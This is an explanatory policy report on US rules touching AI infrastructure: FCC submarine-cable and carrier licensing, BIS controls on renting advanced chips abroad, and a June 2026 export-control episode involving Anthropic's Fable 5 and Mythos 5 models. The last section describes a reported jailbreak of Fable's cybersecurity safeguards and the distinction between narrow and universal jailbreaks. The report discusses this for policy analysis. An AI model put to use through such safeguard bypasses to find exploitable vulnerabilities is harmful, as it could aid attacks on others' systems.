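In August 2025, the FCC put off licensing owners of submarine line terminal equipment (SLTE) so that it could first identify them through a one-time survey of cable licensees. In June 2026, it went ahead without the survey and gave most SLTE owners a blanket licence, which the rule itself grants without an application.

Companies that fall under the foreign-adversary or character presumptions do not get the blanket licence for new equipment. If they already run submarine line terminal equipment (SLTE) on an American cable, they must file an annual report. Akin's *FCC Adopts New Submarine Cable Licensing Regime* (2026) lists eight conditions for blanket licensees, including annual reports on their cable capacity and a plan for cybersecurity and physical security. The FCC can revoke the licence after notice and a hearing.

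To justify this, the FCC had to show that running SLTE counts as operating a cable under the 1921 Act. In its draft, the FCC reasoned that SLTE converts the cable's light signals into electrical signals for networks on land, and that without this conversion the cable carries no usable communications. This argument is more persuasive for a company that runs the SLTE for a whole cable than for one that uses a single fibre in a cable that others own.

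The rule also extends cable licensing into data centres. SLTE used to sit near the beach, but Akin notes that the connection between undersea and land networks has moved to data centres much further inland. The operator of SLTE in such a data centre needs a licence, but the owner of AI chips in the same building does not, because the FCC reads its authority under the Act as ending where the signal enters the land network.

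The June order also added safeguards for the rest of the cable system. Licensees may not add main equipment that a foreign-adversary company produced, and "produced" includes design and assembly as well as manufacture. They may not use service providers that a foreign adversary controls, that appear on the Covered List, or that can access the cable from a foreign-adversary country. The FCC exempted critical repairs at sea because there are few specialised ships, but licensees must disclose each use of the exemption within 30 days.

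In return, some applicants can avoid Team Telecom by certifying that they meet ten standards, on matters such as foreign ownership, the nationality and location of senior officials, connections to other cables and security controls. The committee then has 30 days to object, and may do so only on specific and credible grounds. The imaginary company in Oregon could not use this route for its first cable, because the first standard requires an applicant to have an earlier licence that went through the process. Greenberg Traurig expects the rules to favour companies with stable, simple ownership over cables with many partners.

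Most of the June rules have not taken effect. The FCC's *Office of International Affairs Announces the Effective Date* (2026) listed a few provisions that would take effect on 25 September 2026. Companies do not have to comply with the others until the Office of Management and Budget has reviewed the paperwork those provisions require and the FCC has announced a date. A similar process delayed the 2025 rules, the last of which took effect in July 2026, eleven months after the vote.

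### Objections to licensing terminal equipment

Microsoft, the Telecommunications Industry Association, the North American Submarine Cable Association and others opposed licences for submarine line terminal equipment (SLTE). Some suggested that owners should register or notify the FCC instead. In its draft, the FCC responds that it needs oversight of the equipment, and that a blanket licence with a limited set of conditions keeps the burden small. Registration would have identified the owners but would not by itself have given the FCC a licence to revoke.

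INCOMPAS, which represents technology companies and smaller internet providers, asked the FCC in its August 2026 comments not to add requirements for SLTE until the survey was complete, and to clarify what the blanket licence covers (INCOMPAS, 2026). The request to wait is reasonable, because the FCC had said in 2025 that it needed the survey to decide how to regulate the equipment. The FCC's position in the June draft was that the blanket licence is only a first step, deliberately lighter than an ordinary cable licence until it has the results, but it also asked for comments on further conditions.

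INCOMPAS also objected to making cable licensees police the SLTE owners on their cables. The June rules already require some of this. A licensee must certify that neither its customers nor their customers will make deals that put a Covered List company in control of SLTE, and Akin reports that the FCC expects "substantial due diligence". The licensee knows its own customers and can write restrictions into their contracts, but it may know very little about a company that leases capacity from one of them.

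### Artificial intelligence and the Anthropic filing

The cable orders mention AI mainly as a reason to build more cables. The FCC's 2025 order has one paragraph headed "Artificial Intelligence and Submarine Cable Systems" among its questions for further comment. The June 2026 draft has no section on AI, but in the introduction the FCC calls cables critical infrastructure for AI and says the new rules will help the United States keep its lead in the technology. The FCC did not propose to license AI models or rented computing in either document.

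Anthropic wrote to the FCC about cable security on 22 January 2026. In its June draft, the FCC cites the letter, along with comments from the Department of Homeland Security and a Washington think tank, as support for licensing SLTE owners. It also cites the letter when it says that growing demand for bandwidth brings risks that call for a new approach to cable security.

The International Connectivity Coalition, an industry group that opposed SLTE licensing, told the FCC on 27 May that Anthropic had misunderstood cables' vulnerabilities and the existing rules (Broadband Breakfast, *Anthropic Gets Subsea Cable Security Wrong, Coalition Tells FCC*, 2026). The FCC published its draft eight days later, and it still cited Anthropic. But Anthropic was only one of several supporters, and the FCC had proposed the licence five months before Anthropic wrote.

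### Carriers, data centres and interconnection

In October 2026 the FCC also tightened its rules for carriers by adopting an order on international section 214 licences, which the law firm Wiley describes in *Unpacking The FCC's International Section 214 Overhaul* (2026). Carriers must generally disclose owners with stakes of 5% or more, down from 10%, and report material changes within 30 days. The FCC will normally refer a carrier to Team Telecom if its equipment, service providers or staff with network access have links to a foreign adversary. Existing carriers cannot add Covered List equipment but may keep what they have.

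These rules do not cover services that Chinese carriers can sell without a section 214 licence. The carriers still have data centres and points of presence (sites where their networks connect to others) in the United States. FCC Chairman Brendan Carr has called their continued operation an "unregulated end run" around the FCC's rules, according to Broadband Breakfast.

On 30 April 2026 the FCC voted 3–0 to advance a proposal to close this gap. *US-China tech split deepens* (Shepardson, 2026) says the proposal would bar China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from operating American data centres. *FCC Proposes Limits on Section 214 Authority* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) explains that the FCC would act by forbidding carriers to interconnect (link networks so that traffic can pass between them) with companies on the Covered List or carriers under foreign-adversary control, including at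 their data centres and points of presence.

The FCC could therefore put a data centre out of business, without ever having licensed it, by barring carriers from connecting to it. This would work poorly against a customer who rents computing in someone else's data centre, because the carrier connects to the building and may not know who is using the machines inside.

Since 1999, carriers have had blanket authority to operate within the United States, subject to revocation. The proposal would also take this authority away from companies that are on the Covered List or under foreign-adversary control. TLP's *FCC Publishes Domestic 214 Covered-List-Based Revocation NPRM in Federal Register* (2026) notes that before the vote the FCC added a question about whether to waive the interconnection ban for particular points of presence.

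American trade groups supported barring Covered List companies from providing telecom service, but many opposed a broad interconnection ban. NCTA, which represents cable companies, said that carriers would struggle to investigate the private ownership of every business partner. China Telecom (Americas) predicted higher costs and slower connections for American carriers. China Unicom's American subsidiary warned that a blanket ban would "fundamentally fracture a critical segment of the global communications network", according to *China Unicom and US telecom group file objections* (Qi, 2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Both Chinese carriers would lose business under the ban, but the American groups' concerns about indirect traffic do not rely on the Chinese carriers' claims.

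The FCC does not appear to have adopted the data-centre or interconnection restrictions since. It took a narrower step on 19 November 2026, barring the three Chinese carriers from direct access to American phone numbers. In *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*, Mack (2026) presents the vote as a measure against both robocalls and Chinese cyber-espionage.

The FCC has to decide what counts as interconnection before it can adopt the wider ban. The trade group USTelecom called this the "threshold issue". If the ban covers only direct links, American carriers can hand their traffic to a carrier in a third country, which passes it to China Telecom. INCOMPAS expects demand for such traffic to continue because of trade, cloud services and personal communications. If the ban also covers indirect links, a carrier would have to know every network that its traffic might cross.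 CTIA, the wireless trade group, warned that this could make it impossible to exchange traffic with some parts of the world. A ban on direct links with exceptions for particular sites would be easier to enforce. It would remove the Chinese carriers' equipment from American exchange points, but American traffic could still reach their networks indirectly.

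## When does renting computing power across a border need a licence?

BIS now controls some rentals of data-centre machines through its rules on the chips inside them. Its November 2026 rule covers rentals to D:5 companies at foreign data centres above 12 million aggregate TPP, or about 758 Nvidia H100 chips. BIS believes an older rule already covered some rentals below that threshold. The FCC has proposed cutting certain data centres off from American carriers, but it does not license the customers who rent the machines.

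BIS's earlier advice that selling computing power is not an export still applies to most cloud computing. The new rule is an exception.

### The cloud opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014

BIS gave this advice in advisory opinions, its written answers to companies that ask how the rules apply to their plans. In January 2009 it said that a provider of grid or cloud computing, in which customers run calculations on somebody else's machines, was selling a service outside the EAR because the customer received nothing controlled. WilmerHale describes this guidance as widely cited.

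In 2011 BIS applied similar reasoning to a cloud company's own staff. It said the company did not need deemed-export licences for foreign administrators who might see controlled technology that customers had stored on its system, because the company was not the exporter of its customers' data. The third opinion was the 2014 one on using cloud software without downloading it.

All three opinions concerned transfers between a cloud company and its customers or staff. BIS did not consider what the hardware seller should have to find out about those customers. That omission mattered little until October 2022, when BIS began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China, which gave companies there a reason to rent computing power abroad.

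### Chips "for" a Chinese company

The 2022 controls depended mainly on where the chips were going, so a Chinese cloud company could order them for a data centre in a country BIS had not restricted. BIS closed that route with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). From 17 November 2023, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. The regulation, § 744.23 of the EAR, gives the example of a Chinese cloud provider located abroad.

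The word "for" is easy to apply when the Chinese company buys the chips itself, but harder when a Malaysian company buys them, installs them in its own building and rents them to a Chinese tenant. Under the 2009 opinion, the tenant receives only a service. But if the Malaysian company ordered the chips to fulfil its contract with the tenant, and the tenant uses all of them, they seem to have been for the tenant. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says the older rules "arguably did not prevent" this kind of remote access.

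WilmerHale reports that, in the November 2026 rule, BIS interprets § 744.23 as already applying when the D:5 company is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, with more than 50% of its computing power. BIS adds that companies in violation "should submit a voluntary self-disclosure", so a supplier that read "for" more narrowly in 2024 may now have old shipments to report.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

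In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the much broader *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to send the most advanced chips to any country. Exceptions and quotas determined how many chips could go where.

Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a first tier of 18 countries. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), others faced a cumulative quota of 790 million TPP per country from 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. BIS could raise the quota by up to 100% for a country whose government promised to protect the chips.

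Small orders could avoid the licence, up to a limit of 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year, or about 1,700 H100s, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). Large data-centre operators could apply for approval as validated end users, either universally or in a particular country. Universal approval limited how much of its AI computing power an operator could put in different parts of the world.

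This would have affected renting mostly by limiting the supply of chips. A Chinese developer could still have looked for chips to rent in Thailand, for example, but would have found fewer. The rule dealt with cloud services more directly in a new "red flag", a warning sign that a company must resolve before going ahead. It concerned American cloud providers that train an advanced model for a foreign company's American subsidiary and then hand over the weights.

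BIS never enforced the new requirements. The rule took effect immediately, but companies had 120 days to comply, and BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the requirements. They stayed in the regulations until BIS rescinded them in November 2026.

### Eighteen months of guidance

BIS announced no replacement in May 2025, but it issued a policy statement about training AI models for companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. According to Mondaq, supplying chips or services to a data centre for such training would count as a red flag for weapons of mass destruction or military-intelligence uses. BIS could add a foreign company to the Entity List for training a model capable of supporting those uses.

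The statement gave suppliers a reason to ask about a data centre's customers, but it did not create a general requirement to get a licence for renting. A supplier with good evidence of an ordinary commercial use could still resolve the red flag and ship.

The decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule also caused confusion about the older controls. In January 2025 BIS had moved the D:5-company requirement for the most powerful chips from § 744.23 to § 742.6, as part of the new worldwide licence. The requirement for a group of less powerful chips stayed in § 744.23. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide licence, exporters asked whether the older requirement for the most powerful chips had lapsed with it. If it had, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia would have needed a licence for the weaker chips but not the stronger ones.

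BIS rejected that reading on 31 May 2026, in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). The 2023 requirement had never stopped applying, so exporters still needed a licence to send the chips to D:5 companies anywhere outside the United States. BIS told "bona fide" data-centre operators that, "until further notice", they could keep using and servicing the chips they had. Crowell & Moring presents the guidance as an answer to industry confusion, but BIS had caused that confusion and took a year to answer it.

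The guidance did not settle what happened when a Chinese subsidiary abroad rented the chips from somebody else.

### How § 744.24 works

BIS released an interim final rule on this question on 16 November 2026 and published it three days later. An interim final rule takes effect before the public has commented. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Agencies don't usually say this about their own regulations, and WilmerHale sees the statement as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

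The new section of the EAR, § 744.24, requires a licence when four things are true:

1. The items are advanced chips, servers that contain them, or related software and technology.
2. They are going to, or are already in, a data centre outside the United States.
3. The data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to or for a D:5 company.
4. The company that supplies or transfers the items knows this.

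National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) lists the covered classifications, which include the main AI chips but not separate high-bandwidth memory. Many American export controls have a *de minimis* exception for foreign-made products with only a small share of American content. Jones Day says the BIS rule has no such exception, so a manufacturer cannot avoid it by putting covered American chips in an expensive foreign-made server.

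Katten describes the control as applying to data centres "anywhere in the world", while Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) refers to data centres outside the United States. In practice, both descriptions cover the same data centres, because chips that have never left the United States have not been exported, reexported or transferred in-country.

**The customer.** Most of the law firms define the restricted customer by where it or its ultimate parent is headquartered. Jones Day's broader description also includes companies owned or controlled by people in D:5 countries. The difference would matter for a start-up headquartered in Singapore and owned by two Chinese citizens, because it has no parent company in China. The broader description may come from the customer checks, which cover direct and indirect ownership. An operator therefore has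 to ask about the two owners whether or not their nationality triggers the licence.

**Indirect customers.** Using an intermediary does not avoid the rule. If a reseller in Singapore rents 1,000 H100s in Thailand and passes the access on to a company in Shenzhen, the Shenzhen company counts as the user. Jones Day and Katten say the rule also covers a customer that uses the chips to train or provide models for a D:5 company. The supplier could therefore still need a licence if the Singapore firm did all the training itself and delivered a finished model, without anyone in China logging in.

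This part of the rule is the hardest to comply with. An operator can check which company signed its contract and, with more effort, who owns that company. It is much less likely to find out who will eventually buy a model the customer is training.

### Counting the chips

BIS adds up the computing power at one data centre, or across "linked data centers" that share resources and workloads "as a unified whole". Katten reads this to include sites that balance workloads or copy data between them. An operator that splits a customer's 1,500 chips between two neighbouring buildings but runs them as one system must count their computing power together.

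It is less clear whether several customers count together. National Law Review and Katten describe a threshold for access by "a" D:5 company. WilmerHale writes that BIS counts the access that covered "companies" receive at a data centre, which suggests combining their access. Suppose two unrelated Chinese firms each rent 500 H100s in the same building. Each has 7.9 million TPP, below the threshold, but together they have 15.8 million. A cautious operator would count them together until BIS says otherwise.

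The threshold is also based on how much computing power a customer can use at once, apparently regardless of how long the rental lasts. A customer could rent 700 H100s for three years without exceeding it, but would exceed it by renting 800 for a weekend, which provides far less computing in total.

### What suppliers and operators have to find out

"Knowledge" in the EAR includes being aware that something is highly probable, as Jones Day points out, so a supplier cannot protect itself by choosing not to ask. BIS expects the supplier to obtain and keep records of the data centre's know-your-customer checks, including whether D:5 persons own or control any of the customers.

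The law firms differ on what happens when a data centre refuses to answer. WilmerHale and Katten say BIS will presume the supplier knew of a prohibited use, while National Law Review and Jones Day call the refusal a red flag that the supplier has to resolve. A supplier might resolve a red flag with other evidence, such as public company records, but a presumption sounds harder to overcome. Shipping before getting an answer would be unwise in either case.

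A supplier that ships without a licence must also tell the recipient that it will need BIS's permission if it later begins to provide restricted access. This notice matters because the rule, as WilmerHale explains, applies to anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, including an operator that had no part in importing it. The notice also makes it harder for an operator to claim ignorance of the American rule.

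If BIS sees an unacceptable risk that a company's items will end up in restricted use, it can send the company an is-informed letter requiring a licence even where the general test does not.

### Existing rentals and recommender systems

The 90-day deadline for data centres that already provide "significant" computing power to D:5 companies falls on 17 February 2027. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not define "significant" in this passage, though it probably meant the 12 million threshold, and did not say which prohibition the licence would lift. The Vanguard USA reports that operators who miss the deadline may face restrictions on future exports. Such restrictions could be as serious as a fine for a data centre that needs to replace its chips every few years.

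Companies whose shipments were already on the way when BIS published the rule had a shorter transition. They could follow the old rules if they completed the shipment within 30 days.

The main exception is for commercial recommender systems. A Chinese shopping site could rent several thousand chips abroad to decide which products to show its customers, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for ranking, filtering or suggesting things, and it may not generate new content. If the shopping site also used the chips to run a chatbot that answers customers' questions, it would lose the exception.

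The word "designed" could cause trouble even without a chatbot. A company might use its recommender only to rank products but build it from a general-purpose language model, which arguably was not designed exclusively for that purpose.

### The five countries

The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the buyer plans to do with them. BIS cites "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" as the reason and may add other countries.

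American-headquartered recipients that use the exemption must still comply with § 744.24. An American cloud company could receive 5,000 chips in Malaysia without a licence but need one to rent 800 of them to a developer in Beijing. A Malaysian-owned competitor would need a licence for the delivery, even if it had no Chinese customers. For locally owned data centres in these countries, the destination requirement may matter more than the 12 million threshold, because BIS can ask about their customers before they receive any chips.

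Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a sixth country, the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved companies. Other firms' summaries list only five. They may leave out the UAE because they cover only new requirements, and BIS already required licences for most of the Middle East, including the UAE, before the Diffusion Rule.

### What 12 million TPP can do

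TPP is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of its operations. Dividing the threshold by 16 therefore gives the speed it allows with 16-bit numbers, which is 750,000 trillion (7.5 × 10^17) operations a second.

In practice, chips can't sustain that speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data. At a typical 40% utilisation, the threshold allows about 3 × 10^17 operations a second. If developers use 8-bit numbers instead, the chips can do up to twice as many operations for the same TPP. The table shows how long training runs of three sizes would take at 40% utilisation.

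| Size of training run | With 16-bit numbers | With 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 39 days | 19 days |
| 2 × 10^25 operations | 2.1 years | 1.1 years |
| 10^26 operations | 10.6 years | 5.3 years |

Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations. A developer that stayed just under the threshold would need a year or two to perform that many. By then the model would be badly out of date, so the developer could not train a competitive frontier model from scratch.

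The same chips are much more useful for other work. They could train a smaller model in a few weeks, adapt an existing one, run experiments or serve a finished model to customers. For each token (piece of a word) it processes, a model performs roughly two operations per parameter (learned number) it uses. If a model uses 100 billion parameters per token and the chips run at only 10% utilisation, they could produce about 375,000 tokens a second, enough for about 7,500 people to receive 50 tokens a second each at the same time.

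A much higher threshold would have been enough to stop Chinese companies from training frontier models abroad. At 12 million TPP, BIS will also have to consider applications for medium-sized research projects and commercial chatbots. A customer renting newer chips with twice an H100's TPP can rent only half as many without a licence.

The threshold is generous compared with the rules on buying chips. A D:5 company needs a licence to buy a single H100 but can now rent 757 of them without triggering § 744.24. WilmerHale calls the threshold "notably low" and points out that the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. But that exception was for small shipments to buyers around the world, whereas the new threshold concerns companies that cannot freely buy these chips.

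There is a reasonable case for a low limit, because customers can rent from more than one data centre. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s in each of 20 unlinked data centres and have 14,000 in total. It would struggle to train one large model on them, since the chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly, and sharing the work might turn the sites into "linked" data centres. But it could quite easily use them to serve a chatbot or run separate experiments. If the limit were ten times higher, the same 20 contracts could provide 140,000 chips.

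So the rule limits the size of each rental much more strictly than a customer's total. To limit the total just as strictly, BIS would have to know what each D:5 company rents from every provider in the world.

BIS's reading of the older § 744.23 adds a second test, which depends on the customer's share of the data centre. The two tests can give different answers:

| H100s in the data centre | H100s rented by one D:5 company | More than 50% of the computing power? | More than 12 million TPP? |
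|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | Yes | No |
| 2,000 | 700 | No | No |
| 2,000 | 800 | No | Yes |
| 1,000 | 900 | Yes | Yes |

The first row may surprise small operators. On BIS's reading, an exporter would have needed a licence to supply 100 chips to a company in Thailand that was buying them to rent them all to one Chinese customer, even though the rental is far below the new threshold.

### Does BIS have the power to do this?

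ECRA authorises BIS to control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items, whether Americans or foreigners carry them out. It also lets BIS control certain activities of Americans, such as support for weapons programmes. It does not expressly mention remote access, so BIS needs to show that § 744.24 controls items and not merely a service that one foreign company sells to another.

BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", according to The Vanguard USA. Export licensing has long depended partly on how the buyer will use an item. An ordinary pump may need a licence if the seller knows it will go into a missile factory, and BIS can argue that the same reasoning applies to a chip going into a data centre for Chinese developers. On this view, the 2009 opinion was right about the cloud company's service but did not guarantee that anyone could ship the company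 its hardware.

Critics can reply that BIS has relabelled a service as a transfer. WilmerHale argues that the agency appears to be regulating the service that non-Americans provide. It is odd to call a customer the chip's new end user if that customer receives no chip, software or technology. The end use may not have changed either, since a data centre that switches from a Malaysian bank to a Chinese developer is still renting out computing power.

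BIS's position is strongest when an exporter is about to ship new chips and knows that a D:5 company will rent them. BIS is then allowing or refusing a real export based on the chips' expected use. Its position is weaker when a data centre takes on a Chinese customer years after the chips arrived, because BIS has to treat a new rental contract as a transfer of the hardware.

BIS's argument is weakest for rentals that already existed in November 2026. If a data centre has rented the same 800 chips to the same Chinese company since 2024, nothing has moved and neither the use nor the user has changed, so it is hard to see what has been exported or transferred. This may be why WilmerHale could not find the prohibition behind the 90-day deadline. BIS would have a better argument if the original shipment had broken § 744.23, because the EAR also restrict dealings in unlawfully exported items. But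 if the data centre has 2,000 chips, a customer renting 800 of them would not meet the 50% test.

The critics' best evidence that BIS lacks authority over remote access is the Remote Access Security Act, which BIS supported and the House passed by 369 votes to 22. According to WilmerHale, Congress described the bill as expanding BIS's authority under ECRA to restrict foreign adversaries' remote access to technology, including AI chips. BIS would not seem to need the expansion if it already had that authority.

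That inference has limits, because an agency may ask Congress for an express power to avoid a lawsuit, even if it thinks it would win. The bill would also have given BIS direct authority over remote access, which the November rule does not. BIS would not have needed to find an export or transfer first, so it could potentially have covered a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States. BIS could therefore consistently claim some authority over foreign data centres while asking for more.

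The House vote did not change the law, although Li (2026), in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, presented it as the moment American controls stopped being "limited by geography". The Senate's version defines cloud services more narrowly. If Congress enacted it, companies outside the definition could argue that lawmakers had deliberately excluded them, which might leave BIS with less authority than it claims now. If neither version becomes law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to introduce a new bill.

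Companies can send BIS comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, about a month before existing rentals need a licence. BIS could use the comments to decide whether several customers count together and what "significant" means, but it cannot give itself authority that ECRA does not provide. A foreign operator that doubts this authority still has a strong reason to apply for a licence, because BIS controls its supply of new chips even if it cannot control the rentals.

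## Can a state require a licence for access to a model?

The United States required such a licence for 18 days in June 2026. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person could receive two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied within hours, and the department lifted the requirement before any court had decided whether export law allowed it to impose one. Before June 2026, the only licence requirement that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had placed on AI models themselves was a 2025 control on copies of their weights, which it never enforced.

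### The 2025 control on weights

In January 2025, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS added the weights of some closed models to its list of controlled items, under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. The entry covers models whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations, about five times what outsiders estimate GPT-4 took. According to a summary of the rule on Mondaq, BIS did not believe any existing model met the criteria but expected the most advanced ones to do so soon.

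An exporter would have needed a licence to send these weights to any country. BIS made an exception for companies headquartered in a favoured group of countries, and planned to refuse most other applications. It also left three kinds of weights outside the control:

- weights that a developer had already published;
- weights of a closed model built from a published one, if the extra training took no more than 10^25 operations or 10% of the total, whichever was higher;
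- weights of a closed model that took less training than the largest published model.

The last exclusion meant that the threshold could rise. If someone had published a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the control would no longer have covered any closed model below that size. There was little point in restricting a model when an adversary could download a comparable one for free. But a Chinese company could apparently have loosened the American control by publishing a large enough model.

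The control covered copies of a model, not its use. Weights are a file, and sending a file abroad easily fits the EAR's definition of an export, but a chatbot user never receives that file. The developer also can't see what someone does with a copy or cut off their access to it. Even BIS's warning to cloud providers, a red flag in the *AI Diffusion Rule*, concerned the risk that weights would go abroad without a licence.

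BIS left ECCN 4E091 in the regulations until November 2026 but did not enforce it. According to Pillsbury, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, had found that the planned repeal was not yet final. Holland & Knight notes that BIS removed both the classification and a companion rule that had extended the control to some weights produced abroad with American technology.

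Even if BIS had been enforcing the control in June 2026, it would not have reached Fable's ordinary customers.

### Eighteen days in June 2026

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had the same underlying capabilities, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic offered Mythos to selected users and released Fable to the public with more safeguards, including blocks on cybersecurity tasks.

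On 2 June the White House had released an executive order that set up voluntary cooperation between developers and the government on new frontier models. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the government a preview before release. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that, two days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by independent assessors.

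Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June. Bloomberg saw a copy and reported, in an article carried by Business Standard, that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required an "individually-validated license" before any export, reexport or transfer of the models. The requirement covered every destination and every "foreign person", wherever located. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

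Under the EAR, people who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents are generally foreign persons. A German engineer with a green card could therefore keep using Fable in California, while a German colleague on a work visa could not. An internet address may show where each of them is, but not their citizenship or immigration status. The requirement took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' status, so it disabled both models for everyone.

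More time would have helped with individual users, but not as much with corporate ones. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, on Mondaq, that companies build models into internal tools and autonomous agents, which send requests automatically. An American bank might be a permitted customer, but its foreign employees could reach the model through the bank's software without opening an Anthropic account.

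On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. Bove reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access. The exemption did not cover Fable 5.

On 30 June, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic announced that day that it would begin restoring access on 1 July (announcement reproduced in Willison, 2026).

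**1 July.** Anthropic began restoring access to Fable 5 worldwide in its chatbot, developer platform and other products, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). RANE's *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026) notes that another Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, would take over some routine tasks, including coding and debugging.

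Anthropic also said it would give federal authorities future frontier models to test before release, and dedicate research teams to the government's concerns. It said it would work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to develop a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks (ways of bypassing a model's safeguards) and a shared plan for responding to them. Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

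These appear to be promises, not licence conditions. The government restored users' access through an exemption and then a withdrawal, so Anthropic does not seem to have a licence that could carry conditions. It would not breach a licence if it stopped giving previews, but the Commerce Department could send another letter.

Such a threat may have influenced OpenAI's next release. On 26 June the company began offering GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. It did so at the government's request, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, and called the limit a short-term step. HSF Kramer question how voluntary pre-release review can be after what happened to Anthropic.

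### What the government and Anthropic said

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest account of the government's reasons. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents it alongside Anthropic's account. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable that he considered serious enough to make a cyber weapon operable. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused.

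Other officials also blamed Anthropic's response. One attributed the controls to the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Another told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (Transformer, *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*).

Anthropic thought the jailbreak was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a technique that essentially consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique found a few simple, known vulnerabilities. Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

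Anthropic distinguished this kind of narrow jailbreak from a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of cyber capabilities. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. The company argued that no developer could currently prevent every narrow jailbreak, so holding all developers to the same standard would essentially halt new releases.

Each account has some support. Bove, citing Politico, reports that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, which fits what the officials said. Anthropic had also kept Mythos from the general public, so it evidently agreed that the underlying capabilities were dangerous without safeguards. But the letter contained no evidence that Fable's safeguards had failed badly enough to release those capabilities, and Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 is a serious objection if accurate.

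Critics also asked why the government had singled out one company. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Rozenshtein reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the export controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. The Cato Institute argued that if the restrictions were lawful and necessary, the administration should apply them to other developers' models with advanced cyber capabilities. The request to OpenAI suggests that officials were worried about other companies' models too, but only Anthropic faced penalties.

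### Is using a hosted model an export?

Lutnick's letter relied on two legal provisions. One was § 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, calls the Commerce Department's use of it novel because the department treated a whole model as controlled technology, whereas the 2025 rule had covered only weights, and treated remote access to the model as a "release" of that technology.

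The law defines technology as information necessary for developing, producing or using some other item. Mayer Brown note that the letter did not identify any such item. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier, so its drafters are very unlikely to have meant AI models.

The objection to calling access a release is stronger. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. BIS said in a 2016 rule that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not a release. BIS's older advice on cloud computing and the House's vote for a bill to give BIS power over remote access also support the objection.

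The government could reply that access lets a rival copy the model indirectly through distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this. But the EAR's treatment of ordinary software counts against the argument. Showing a foreign person in the United States a program's source code, which people can read, may be a deemed export. Giving that person the object code, which the computer runs, is not, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source. Distillation would also be a better reason to restrict bulk querying than to stop a lawyer from asking ten questions a day.

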